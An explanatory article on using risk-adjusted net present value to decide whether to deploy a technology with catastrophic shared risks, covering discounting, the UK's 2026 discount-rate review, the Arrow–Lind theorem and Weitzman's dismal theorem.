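# Negative risk-adjusted net present value as a test for deploying a technology, and where it fails when the loss is shared by everyone

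## What does it mean for a technology to have a negative risk-adjusted net present value?

Net present value (NPV) is a project's future benefits minus its costs, each reduced according to how far in the future it falls. Firms use it to choose investments, and governments use it to judge public spending. The usual rule is to reject a project whose NPV is below zero, because its costs outweigh its benefits when both are expressed in today's money. A risk-adjusted NPV accounts for uncertain results by weighting each possible outcome by its probability and, in some versions, deducting a further amount because people dislike risk.

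Applied to a new technology, the rule is not to deploy it if its expected benefits are smaller than its costs plus the expected loss from a catastrophe. People have made versions of this calculation for particle colliders, pathogen research and advanced AI. The rule works best when the decision-maker would also suffer the loss and could prevent it by not deploying. It is much less dependable when the loss would fall on everyone, because the decision-maker may bear only a small part of it or may expect a rival to deploy and cause it anyway.

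### Discounting and the zero line

To compare sums that arrive at different times, an analyst picks a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future benefits and costs shrink, and divides each sum by one plus that rate for every year of waiting. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the UK Treasury commissioned, give the standard formula for an amount due in year t at a discount rate r:

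present value = (expected benefits at t − expected costs at t) / (1 + r)^t

Adding up the results for every year gives the NPV. Take a project that costs £100 today and pays back a single sum in five years, with a discount rate of 3%:

- If it pays back £120, the present value of that sum is £103.50 and the NPV is +£3.50.
- If it pays back £110, the present value of that sum is £94.90 and the NPV is −£5.10.

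The £110 project returns more than the £100 put in but still fails the test, because £100 growing at 3% a year would have reached about £116 over the same five years.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives two main reasons for reducing future sums. People prefer to have things sooner, and they will probably be richer later, when an extra pound will do less for them. The discount rate matters a great deal over long periods. The UK government used a headline rate of 3.5% for over two decades and cut it to 3% in 2026 (University of York, 2026). At the old rate, £100 due in thirty years was worth about £36 today, and at the new rate it is worth about £41. Both rates apply to sums already adjusted for general inflation.

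The old 3.5% discount rate included one percentage point for what HM Treasury called catastrophic or "systemic" risk. This was mainly an allowance for disasters unrelated to the project, such as a natural disaster that disrupts it. A catastrophe that the project itself might cause needs its own term in the sum, rather than an adjustment to the discount rate.

### Adding a catastrophe

Suppose that a technology will either work safely, with probability π, or cause a catastrophe, with probability 1 − π. Success brings a prize worth V, a catastrophe costs D, and the investment I is gone either way. The value of deploying is then

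πV − (1 − π)D − I

One set of numbers, in arbitrary units, will serve as an example throughout. The prize V is 100, the investment I is 10 and the probability of safe deployment π is 0.9. Two parties are exposed to the catastrophe, and it would cost each of them D = 1,000. If they race, the loser gets no share of the prize (S = 0). For the party that deploys, the sum is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 − 100 − 10 = −20

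So a technology that works nine times out of ten, and pays ten times its cost when it works, has a negative risk-adjusted NPV.

Grouping the terms slightly differently gives the same result and makes the role of the catastrophe clearer. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) splits a technology's expected social cost into its cost without a catastrophe plus a "catastrophe premium" multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. The premium is the extra cost if a catastrophe happens. In the example, deployment without a catastrophe is worth 100 − 10 = 90. A catastrophe destroys the prize of 100 and does 1,000 in damage, so the premium is 1,100. Multiplying it by the one-in-ten probability of catastrophe gives 110, and the result is 90 − 110 = −20.

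The formula has no discount rate because V, D and I are already present values, discounted to the moment of deployment. This is easy to forget when the benefit would come soon and the catastrophe much later. At 3% a year, damage of about 2,430 from a catastrophe thirty years after deployment counts as 1,000 in the formula.

The example technology fails the test because its possible loss is systemic, meaning that it would fall on all or most of society at once, whoever caused it. Such a loss can exceed the investment I, and it reaches people who invested nothing and had no say. When an ordinary project fails, such as a drug that does not work or a factory that never finds customers, its backers lose only what they invested. If the example technology could fail only in that way, D would be zero and the value of deploying would be 90 − 10 = +80. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic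 Risk* (Tan, 2026) contrasts systemic loss with the losses in earlier economic models of investment races, which assumed that a player whose project failed could lose no more than its sunk investment.

### How safe is safe enough?

Setting the value to zero and solving for π gives the break-even probability, the level of safety at which deployment just pays:

π = (D + I) / (D + V) = 1,010 / 1,100 ≈ 0.918

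The example technology, at 0.9, falls a little short. If D doubles to 2,000, the break-even probability rises to 2,010 / 2,100, or about 0.957. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe falls from 8.2% to 4.3%, so doubling the damage roughly halves the acceptable risk. When D is much larger than the prize, this maximum is about (V − I) / D. However large the loss, as long as it is finite, the rule allows some small chance of it in return for a prize worth more than the investment.

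The answer is also very sensitive to π. Each percentage point added to π raises the result by a hundredth of V + D, which in the example is 11 units, more than the whole investment. Someone who put π at 0.92 rather than 0.90 would get 92 − 80 − 10 = +2 and deploy. Few people could estimate the safety of an untried technology to within two percentage points, and those best placed to try are often its developers, who may be too optimistic. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, calls over-optimism about key assumptions a proven tendency and tells officials to correct for it. It also tells them to calculate "switching values", the values at which a key assumption would stop an option from being worth its cost, and the break-even probability is one such value.

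Experts who disagree about π can still agree on whether to deploy if their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even figure. Two experts who put the safety of the example technology at 0.95 and 0.99 disagree by a factor of five about the risk, yet by this rule both should deploy. If their estimates are 0.90 and 0.93, the break-even figure lies between them, and the decision depends on which of them is right.

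### Two meanings of "risk-adjusted"

So far, adjusting for risk has meant only subtracting the expected loss, which is the size of the loss times its probability. Tan's paper uses "negative risk-adjusted net present value" in this sense. It models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which rational players deploy even though their own risk-adjusted value is negative. The players are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average result and not about how widely the possible results vary.

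Most people dislike risk, and much of economics and finance uses "risk-adjusted" in a stronger sense that includes a charge for that dislike. In the example, whoever deploys faces a 90% chance of gaining 90 and a 10% chance of losing 1,010, which averages −20. A cautious person would pay more than 20 to escape that gamble, so their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as the gamble, is lower than −20. How much lower depends on how strongly they dislike risk. Freeman and Groom describe two ways to include this in a present value. An analyst can replace expected benefits with certainty equivalents or raise the discount rate. They recommended the second for ordinary public projects, and their 3% discount rate consists of 2% for time and 1% for risk.

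Which meaning an author intends matters most when the expected value is close to zero. At a safety level of 0.92, the example technology has an expected value of +2, so a risk-neutral party would deploy it. A risk-averse party bearing the whole gamble might well refuse, because the average gain of 2 comes with an 8% chance of losing 1,010. If the expected value is negative before any charge for risk, a risk-averse party facing the same gamble has even more reason not to deploy than a risk-neutral one. A negative value in Tan's sense is therefore a fairly strong reason not to deploy, since the result does not assume risk aversion.

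### Whose losses, compared with what, and at what price?

The sum of −20 depends on both the technology and some choices the analyst made before calculating it.

One of them is whose gains and losses to include. A project's private value is the NPV counting only the decision-maker's gains and losses, and its social value is the NPV counting everyone's. The −20 is a private value because it includes the deploying party's own loss of 1,000 but not the other party's equal loss. Tan's social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about both parties, counts D twice and therefore requires a safety level of 0.957. At any safety level between 0.918 and 0.957, the technology has a positive private value but a negative social value.

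A calculation of value to everyone has to define who "everyone" is. HM Treasury defines social value as value to UK residents, and tells officials to count effects on businesses, households, charities and other public bodies as well as on their own department. That scope is sensible for a railway, but for a technology that could do damage worldwide it would leave out most of the people at risk.

The baseline, meaning what would happen if the decision-maker did not deploy, matters just as much. The −20 is correct only if nobody else would deploy either, so that holding back leaves the decision-maker at zero. If a rival is ready to deploy a technology that is no safer, holding back leaves the decision-maker with a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 and no chance of the prize, and deploying may be the better choice.

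HM Treasury deals with the same problem in more ordinary settings. It asks officials to compare each proposal with "business as usual", which does not mean doing nothing, because people and organisations will go on pursuing their own aims. Outcomes that would have happened anyway count as "deadweight", and only the remainder is the proposal's own effect. By this definition, a catastrophe that a rival would have caused regardless is deadweight. HM Treasury also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes action look better than it is. A developer who exaggerates its rivals' recklessness makes the same mistake, and has an obvious motive to do so. Officials should normally show the full costs and benefits of every option, including business as usual, instead of treating the baseline as zero and showing only the differences. Applied to a new technology, the same practice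 would let readers see what the author has assumed about a world without the project.

The price of the catastrophe, D, has to come from an argument, because nobody buys or sells the end of a society. A calculation by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, shows how much the result can depend on D. He considered the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) sets out his calculation in the same form as the one above. The benefits were $2.1 billion and the costs $1.7 billion. The probability of catastrophe was one in ten million a year for ten years, or one in a million overall, and the price of human extinction was $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, and the collider's net benefit was −$100 million.

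With the other inputs fixed, valuing humanity at $400 trillion would have brought the result to exactly zero, and any lower value would have made the collider look worthwhile. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether humanity is worth $400 trillion or $500 trillion. The figure for the yearly research benefits was also poorly supported, and *The Black Hole Case* points out that Posner had plucked it "out of the air".

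Economists can constrain the cost they assign to a catastrophe, mostly by asking what risk of death people accept in exchange for something else they want. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which also models two firms racing under a risk of disaster, draws on research in which the answer depends on how good life is compared with being dead. The better a person's life, the less risk they will take for still higher consumption. On that approach, a catastrophe costs more when the people who would suffer it are better off, so the same technology could pass the test in a poor and miserable society and fail in a comfortable one.

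### Why use the rule at all?

Although the calculation relies heavily on judgment, it is useful mainly because it forces supporters of deployment to put a number on the chance of disaster, which other people can then challenge. Vaguer standards, such as "acceptable risk" or "reasonable precaution", let supporters avoid the question. The rule also makes comparison possible. A government is inconsistent if it bans one technology over a one-in-a-million risk of disaster but funds another whose risk is a hundred times higher, with similar potential damage and benefits. People can see this only by comparing the numbers. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which argues for much stricter limits on the risks of collider experiments, still calls such calculations and comparisons "indispensable in rationalising risk policy". It also accepts that benefits belong in the discussion,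 since no risk is worth taking without one.

The institutions that rely most on NPV treat it as only one part of a decision. HM Treasury has officials rank options by their measured value, but also requires them to weigh effects that nobody can value in money, the uncertainty of the estimates, and how gains and losses fall on different groups and places. Freeman and Groom think a standard discount rate is the wrong tool for what they call transformational projects, the largest and most complex ones, and recommend a detailed study of the effects on welfare instead. One of their reasons is that such a project may change the economy's growth rate, and expected growth is one of the inputs the government uses to calculate its discount rate. This reason applies to any technology powerful enough to put a whole society at risk.

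## How is risk put into a present value, and when does spreading a loss make it vanish?

The risk premium of a gamble is the amount above the expected loss that a cautious person would pay to avoid it. Economists have argued that a government can often ignore this premium, because it can divide a project's losses among so many taxpayers that each share is too small to notice. That argument works for a loss that can be divided, such as a bridge's cost overrun, but not for a disaster that every taxpayer suffers in full.

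### Certainty equivalents

Suppose a person with wealth of 100 faces an even chance of gaining or losing 50. Their expected wealth is 100, but most people would give something up to avoid the gamble. The amount depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. On that assumption, the certainty equivalent is √(150 × 50), or about 86.6, and the risk premium is 13.4.

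Now shrink the gamble to a gain or loss of 5. The certainty equivalent is √(105 × 95), or about 99.875, and the premium is only 0.125. The stake is a tenth of what it was, but the premium is about a hundredth. For small gambles the general rule is

risk premium ≈ aσ² / 2

Here σ² is the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, and a measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. If wellbeing is the logarithm of wealth, a is one divided by wealth. In the small gamble, a is 0.01 and σ² is 25, which gives 0.125 as before. In the large gamble, the rule gives 12.5 instead of the true 13.4, so it understates the premium when much of a person's wealth is at stake.

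The premium can decide a close case even for a rich party. At a safety level of 0.92, the example technology has an expected value of +2 for the party that deploys it. A party with logarithmic wellbeing and wealth of 20,000, twenty times the cost of the catastrophe, would still turn it down.

An analyst who uses each year's certainty equivalent in an NPV discounts it at the risk-free rate, the rate for amounts that are certain.

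### Risk-adjusted discount rates

The other method leaves the expected values alone and changes the discount rate. Freeman and Groom point out that for any adjustment to the rate, there is an adjustment to the benefits that gives the same present value. For example, an expected benefit of 100 in thirty years, discounted at their standard rate of 3%, is worth 41 today, and so is a certain benefit of 75 discounted at their risk-free rate of 2%.

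At the same two rates, an expected benefit of 100 one year away is equivalent to a certain 99. An analyst who adds a fixed amount to the rate therefore assumes that risk builds up steadily with time. That is reasonable for road traffic forecasts, which become less accurate further into the future, but poor for a technology whose main danger comes in the first month after launch. Certainty equivalents suit such a technology better because the analyst can set them year by year.

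### Which risks carry a premium

The standard theory of how large the premium should be is the consumption-based capital asset pricing model (CCAPM). It assumes that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poor. A project that pays well in booms and badly in slumps is therefore worth less than its average payoff suggests, while one that pays best in slumps is worth more. If a project's payoffs are unrelated to the state of the economy, they need no correction, however erratic they are, because an investor can hold small stakes in many such projects and let the good and bad results cancel out.

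The discount rate for a project is then

r = r_f + β × λ

where r_f is the risk-free rate and λ is the premium for a claim on the consumption of the whole economy. The project's beta, β, is the percentage by which its net benefits tend to move when total consumption moves by 1%. A toll road whose net revenue falls by 2% when consumption falls by 1% has a beta of 2. A drug trial may be very risky and still have a beta close to zero, since a molecule works or fails regardless of the economy. A vaccine stockpile, which is most useful in a pandemic, has a negative beta, and its discount rate should be below the risk-free rate.

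Only systematic risk, which moves with the income of the whole economy, earns a premium in this model. It is easily confused with systemic loss, which falls on most of society at once. A recession that reduces traffic on a toll road is a systematic risk, but a mild one. A large enough systemic loss is always a systematic risk, because it lowers the total income against which beta is measured.

In its simplest form, the model sets λ at about γσ_c², where γ is people's aversion to proportional risks and σ_c is the yearly variability of consumption. If γ is 1.25 and consumption typically strays about 2% from its expected path, λ is only 0.05% a year. Freeman and Groom put the UK equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, much higher, at about 5%. Economists have argued for decades about this gap, which may arise partly because investors worry more about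 a rare collapse than about ordinary ups and downs. Freeman and Groom find that allowing for rare disasters raises the model's premium to between 0.3% and 0.5%.

### Why a higher rate can flatter a dangerous project

Firms often raise the discount rate for speculative ventures. This is mostly harmless when the risk is that future profits will not appear, but it is seriously misleading when the risk is a large future loss.

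If an analyst raises the discount rate to account for the risk of a future loss, a project looks better the more dangerous the analyst thinks it is. Suppose a project brings a benefit of 50 now and an expected loss of 100 in thirty years. Raising the rate from 3% to 8% shrinks the expected loss from 41 to 10 in today's money, so the project's NPV rises from 9 to 40.

| Discount rate | Expected loss of 100 in 30 years, valued today | Certain loss in 30 years that counts the same | NPV of the project |
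|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 18 | +40 |
| 3% | 41 | 75 | +9 |
| 2% (risk-free) | 55 | 100 | −5 |
| 1.5% | 64 | 116 | −14 |

The certain losses in the table show the mistake more plainly than the NPVs do. Anyone who discounts the loss at 8% treats a gamble with an average loss of 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 18. Someone who fears the gamble should be willing to accept a certain loss of more than 100 to avoid it, and only the 1.5% rate, of the four, implies this. A certain loss below 100 makes sense for costs that rise in good times, such as wear on a busy road, because people can then afford them more easily.

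A catastrophe is the opposite sort of cost, since it leaves people poor and each pound they lose matters more. Under the weighting that Freeman and Groom recommend, a pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. If a catastrophe halved everyone's consumption, the first pounds lost would count at about the normal value and the last at 2.4 times that, and the average would be about 1.5 times. An expected loss of 100 from such a catastrophe would then be as bad as a sure loss of about 150. Discounting that over thirty years at 2% gives about 84 today, the same as discounting the original 100 at 0.6%.

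### Spreading a loss

All this assumes that somebody feels the risk, but Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that for many public projects almost nobody does. Their result, the Arrow–Lind theorem, follows from the rule that the risk premium depends on the square of the stake.

Let a project's result have variance σ², and let the government divide that result equally among n people through the tax system. Each person's share has a variance of σ²/n², so each person's risk premium is about aσ²/2n². Adding up the premiums of all n people gives

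total premium ≈ n × aσ²/2n² = aσ²/2n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Take a project whose final cost typically misses its forecast by £100 million (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance). Divide it among 70 million people who each consume £20,000 a year and have logarithmic wellbeing in that consumption. Each person's share of a typical miss is £1.43, and the premium for the whole country comes to about £3,600. No sensible official would spend time on a correction of that size, and Arrow and Lind concluded that a government should judge such projects by their expected value, discounted at the risk-free rate.

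Spreading the risk removes the risk premium but does not change the expected loss. If the project loses £50 million on average, taxpayers lose £50 million in total on average, however many of them there are. The theorem therefore does not justify a project whose expected value is already negative.

### When spreading does nothing

The derivation holds the total loss fixed while the number of people grows, so that each newcomer takes part of the burden from everyone else. Some losses do not divide in this way. If each of n people bears the whole of a loss with variance σ², each has a premium of aσ²/2, and

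total premium ≈ n × aσ²/2 = naσ²/2

which grows with the population. Suppose that a national hazard exposes every one of those 70 million people to a standard deviation of £1,000. Each would pay about £25 to be rid of it, or £1.75 billion between them, and a country with twice the population would pay twice as much.

The example technology's catastrophe costs each of two parties 1,000, and exposing a third would add another 1,000 in damage without reducing the loss to the first two. Anthony Fisher made the same objection about pollution in *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem* (1973). One person's exposure to dirty air does not reduce anyone else's, so a government cannot reduce each citizen's risk by spreading it over more people.

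The theorem also requires that the project's result be unrelated to people's other income. To see why, let y be a person's other income and x the project's result. The variance of y + x/n is

Var(y) + 2Cov(y, x)/n + σ²/n²

where the covariance, Cov(y, x), measures how far income and the project's result move together. The project is responsible for the last two terms. Multiplying them by a/2 to get each person's premium, and then by n, gives

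total premium ≈ a × Cov(y, x) + aσ²/2n

Arrow and Lind showed that the last term would vanish. The covariance term does not contain n, so adding taxpayers does not reduce it. In the £100 million project, suppose each person's income typically varies by 2%, or £400, and its correlation with the project's result is 0.5. The covariance term is then about £1 million, compared with £3,600 for the last term. The covariance term reflects the systematic risk that the CCAPM prices. Spreading does not remove this risk because the project tends to do badly when the incomes of everyone sharing the loss are already down.

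Luc Baumstark and Christian Gollier, in *The Relevance and the Limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (2014), accept the mathematics but object to how governments have used it. Most public investments, such as those in transport or energy, bring larger benefits when the economy does well, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. A government that discounts everything at the risk-free rate will overvalue these projects and undervalue those that protect people in bad times. Freeman and Groom also find the theorem hard to support on the latest evidence, and warn that ignoring systematic risk overstates the value of projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

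The theorem can fairly be defended for roads and hospitals, because the covariance correction is small for a typical project. The £1 million above, for example, is only 1% of the project's standard deviation. But a systemic loss breaks both conditions, since people cannot divide it and it strikes when their other income is collapsing. It may also be too large for the small-gamble formula, which assumes the project changes each person's circumstances only slightly.

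### The UK review of 2026

The UK's recent review of its discount rate put numbers on most of these ideas. Freeman and Groom started with the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the risk-free rate, and added a term for rare disasters:

r = δ + μg + R = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

The first two terms put numbers on the Treasury's two reasons for discounting. δ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. The last term, R, lowers the rate because people who fear a collapse want to save for it, since a sum that is sure to arrive is especially valuable if society might be poor by then. With the same weighting as before, a chance of about 1 in 275 each year that consumption would halve lowers the rate by half a percentage point. Freeman and Groom rounded the result up to 2%, partly because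 inflation-linked government bonds were yielding slightly more than that.

Their estimates of the risk premium did not agree. Reasoning from welfare supported about 0.5%, while evidence from financial markets suggested 1.9% for the average public project. The people they surveyed favoured a premium closer to 1%, and guidelines in comparable countries mostly fell between 0% and 2%. They settled on 1%.

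The CCAPM implies that every project should have its own discount rate, and many of the experts Freeman and Groom consulted strongly supported this. Their reservations were mainly practical. The UK has little good evidence on the betas of public projects, and officials in countries that publish a schedule of betas have often not used it. A department can have its own premium only if it persuades the Treasury that the adjustment is practical, proportionate and supported by evidence.

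They made one general exception, for what they call social insurance projects. These are public measures against severe systemic risks, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. These projects usually bring little benefit, but they bring a great deal in a disaster, when people most need it. The recommended risk premium is −0.5%, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. The Treasury would have to agree to its use in each case.

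The recommended discount rates fall over long horizons, mainly because future economic growth is uncertain. Each rate below applies only to the years in its period, so a sum due in year 50 is discounted at one rate for the first thirty years and at another for the next twenty.

| Years from now | Old standard rate | Recommended standard rate | Recommended social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
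| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

An expected loss of 100 a century from now has a present value of about 8 under the recommended schedule of standard rates and about 34 under the recommended schedule of social insurance rates.

Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited NPV calculations to 125 years, which leaves out any harm that comes later. Freeman and Groom recommend the same explicit welfare analysis for these distant effects, and for decommissioning nuclear sites, as for transformational projects. They also think irreversible outcomes, such as extinction, should be assessed with methods that put a value on keeping options open.

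Freeman and Groom also recommend that officials stop testing how a result changes with the discount rate, because a present value is supposed to express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare and several alternative rates would obscure it. For a technology with early benefits and a late catastrophe, this would hide how much the result depends on the rate. The project in the earlier table, for example, passes at 3% and fails at 2%. They partly address this problem by asking for the undiscounted benefits and costs, year by year, of projects that affect later generations, so that a reader could see a distant loss at its full size.

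### Catastrophe as background

The old 3.5% rate included 1% for catastrophic risk, a term called L. According to Freeman and Groom, L was assumed in the guidance to cover existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project would become obsolete, with no breakdown of the 1% among them.

Adding a term to the discount rate is a reasonable way to handle a disaster that would happen regardless of the project. If there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster will end a new railway's benefits, the chance that they last thirty years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Raising the discount rate by one percentage point has almost exactly the same effect.

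When the technology itself might cause the disaster, this treatment leaves out the main loss. Suppose deployment would raise the yearly chance of a general catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%. The chance of getting through thirty years would fall from 74% to about 71.8%. If the analyst only adds the extra 0.1% to the discount rate, the technology's own benefits in year thirty shrink by about 3%. But society has also taken on an extra 2.2% chance of losing everything else it would have had that year, and the technology's own benefits and costs don't include that loss. A higher L would also reduce the weight of any late damage the analyst had included.

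Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% but justifying it as a premium for systematic risk. Disasters to the economy now enter through R and the risk premium. Freeman and Groom would account for obsolescence in the estimates of benefits, where an analyst can fit it to the project, and would leave individual mortality out of the discount rate. The new structure is easier to defend, but it still doesn't account for a catastrophe caused by the project itself.

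### What is now in force

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would lower the discount rate, as Reuters reported in *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It published its formal response to the review on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and updated the Green Book the same day to reflect the new approach to discounting.

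The government cut the rate to 3% and promised to revisit it every five years. The University of York reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Because eight were not fully accepted, we can't infer from the cut alone that the 1.5% social insurance rate is also in force.

### Should a technology that creates systemic risk get the lower rate?

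Freeman and Groom propose the 1.5% rate for projects that protect society against systemic risks, not for projects that create them, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

A safety programme that removes a small chance of catastrophe in thirty years might prevent an expected loss of 100. As a social insurance project, it would be discounted at 1.5%, making its benefit worth 64 today. A technology that adds the same chance of the same catastrophe would be discounted at the standard 3% rate, so its expected loss would count as only 41. A government that approved both would leave the public facing the same danger as before, yet its accounts would show a gain of 23. Avoiding this requires valuing the risk equally whether a project adds or removes it.

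The lower rate should apply only to the expected loss from the catastrophe. The technology's ordinary benefits would probably rise and fall with the economy, as those of other investments do, so the standard rate suits them. Using 1.5% for everything would also raise the present value of late benefits, which could turn a negative NPV positive if the technology's benefits came mostly after its dangers.

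For the example technology, the lower rate would raise D. Damage of about 2,430 thirty years after deployment counts as 1,000 at the standard rate, but as about 1,550 at 1.5%. Even the higher figure may be too low. The review's −0.5% premium raises an expected loss in thirty years by only about 16% compared with a sure one, whereas under the review's weighting, a catastrophe that halved everyone's consumption would require an increase of about 50%. An analyst who expects damage on that scale would do better to estimate its certainty equivalent directly than to look for a discount rate that gives the right answer.

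## What happens when the worst loss is enormous and its probability is unknown?

An analyst who estimates a certainty equivalent directly needs to know how bad and how likely each outcome is. If the worst outcome would destroy most of what a society consumes, an ordinary NPV can give the wrong answer even when the analyst knows every probability. If nobody knows the probabilities, the expected loss may have no finite value, and economists disagree about what to do in that case.

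### NPV is an approximation for small projects

An NPV calculation assumes that a pound is worth the same to people whether or not the project goes ahead. This is nearly true for a bridge, which leaves most people about as rich as before. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, call such projects marginal, meaning too small to change the growth rate of the economy. They argue that the assumption may be inappropriate for some policies, such as global targets for carbon emissions.

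Let U(C) be the wellbeing that people get from consumption C. If a project changes consumption by x, then

U(C + x) − U(C) ≈ U′(C) × x

where U′(C) is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more pound. An NPV relies on the right-hand side, which is accurate only while x is small compared with C.

Take a technology with a 99% chance of raising everyone's consumption by 10% and a 1% chance of cutting it by 95%. Expected consumption, as a multiple of today's, is

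0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.0895

which is a rise of almost 9%, so the technology looks excellent. Whether people should want it depends on how much worse off they would be after the collapse. Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion, under which people dislike a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. Marginal utility is then C^−γ, where γ is the same aversion to proportional risks as in the CCAPM. Logarithmic wellbeing is the case where γ is 1.

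| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of an extra pound after the collapse, compared with today | Sure change in consumption that is as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | +6.7% |
| 2 | 400 times | −9.1% |
| 3 | 8,000 times | −54% |

A society should accept the technology if its γ is below about 1.6 and refuse it if its γ is higher. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) reports that research in macroeconomics and finance puts γ between 1.5 and 4, so most of the usual values lead to refusal.

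The small-gamble rule understates large risks. At a γ of 3, it gives a premium of only 1.6% of consumption, which leaves an apparent gain of more than 7%. To avoid this error, an analyst has to compare expected wellbeing with and without the technology, as in the explicit welfare analysis that Freeman and Groom recommend for transformational projects.

That comparison needs an accurate probability. At a γ of 3, the technology is acceptable only if the chance of collapse is below about 1 in 2,300. A probability that small is very hard to measure for something that has never happened.

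### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that when a rational forecaster has limited evidence about the spread of possible outcomes, the expected loss from the worst ones can be infinite. He called this result the "dismal theorem." His main example was global warming, but the theorem is more general.

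The argument starts with y, the change in the logarithm of consumption between now and the distant future. A y of −1, for example, means that consumption falls by 63%. Suppose y follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known mean m and an unknown standard deviation s. A bell curve has thin tails, which means that the probability of an outcome falls very quickly as the outcome becomes more extreme.

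The forecaster has to estimate s from n past observations. These give a fair picture of the middle of the curve but little information about the extremes, because few or none of those rare outcomes will be in the record. The true s could be larger than it looks, so the forecaster has to average over all its possible values. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has almost the same shape in the middle but a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. With ten observations and a standard starting assumption about s, the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If the forecaster knew s exactly, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million.

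The next step is to put a price on the future. If s is known, the amount of consumption that people would give up today for one sure extra unit in the future is

β × e^(−γm + γ²s²/2)

where β is a discount for impatience. As in Freeman and Groom's formula for the risk-free rate, expected growth makes a sure future unit less valuable today, and the risk of a poor future makes it more valuable.

The price is finite for any single value of s. When s is unknown, the forecaster must average the price over the possible values of s, and that average is infinite. The probability of a large s falls only as a power of s, roughly as s^−(n+k), where k measures the strength of the forecaster's prior knowledge. The price rises as an exponential function of s², which eventually outgrows any power. More data would increase n and thin the tail, but no finite amount would make the average finite. Weitzman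 proved the result for a wide range of starting distributions, and for any utility function in which relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

This price is the present value of a sure future unit, so an NPV calculation multiplies every sure future benefit and cost by it. If the price is infinite, a project with a small sure future benefit has an infinite NPV, and one with a small sure future cost has an NPV of minus infinity. A project with both has no defined NPV.

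The catastrophe term has a similar problem. When γ is 1 or more, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a fat enough tail can outweigh any benefit from the technology. D in the formula for the break-even probability then grows without limit, and the required level of safety approaches 1. But a society that holds back still faces some chance of ruin from other causes, and if both options have an expected wellbeing of minus infinity, the calculation cannot rank them.

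Weitzman thought only some frightening possibilities deserved this treatment. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past impacts, which corresponds to a large n. For genetically modified crops, he argued that countless combinations of genes had already arisen through evolution, which gives some prior reason to doubt that an artificial one would take over in the wild. For climate change, he thought both kinds of knowledge were scarce. He put the chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C at about 1%, though he called such figures "wildly uncertain". He estimated that this was 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid impact over the next two centuries. By the same reasoning, the theorem matters most for technologies that have no close precedent and no known limit on the damage they could do.

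### A floor based on the value of a life

The infinity comes from levels of consumption at which nobody could survive. If y were −20, for example, consumption would be about two billionths of today's. Weitzman therefore added a floor, a level of consumption below which people die and things cannot get any worse.

He based the floor on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If this value is v times a person's consumption and γ is 2, the floor is

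1 / (1 + v)

as a fraction of present consumption. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for v, which puts the floor at about 1%. He thought the right figure for a catastrophe might be much higher, because the loss would be a civilisation, or even life on Earth, and not one person.

With a floor, the expected cost is finite, but it depends heavily on v. Weitzman gave the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If v is 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. In the same model, the share is 33% if v is 100 and 98% if v is 10,000.

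If the floor is fixed, more data brings the price of a sure future unit closer to its true value. But however much data an analyst has, lowering the floor raises the price without limit, so the analyst cannot choose a very low floor and assume that its exact level makes no difference.

### Which assumption should go?

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus rejects two of Weitzman's assumptions. The first is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, he argues, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. The second is that the uncertain quantity has no upper limit. He estimates from Antarctic ice cores that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

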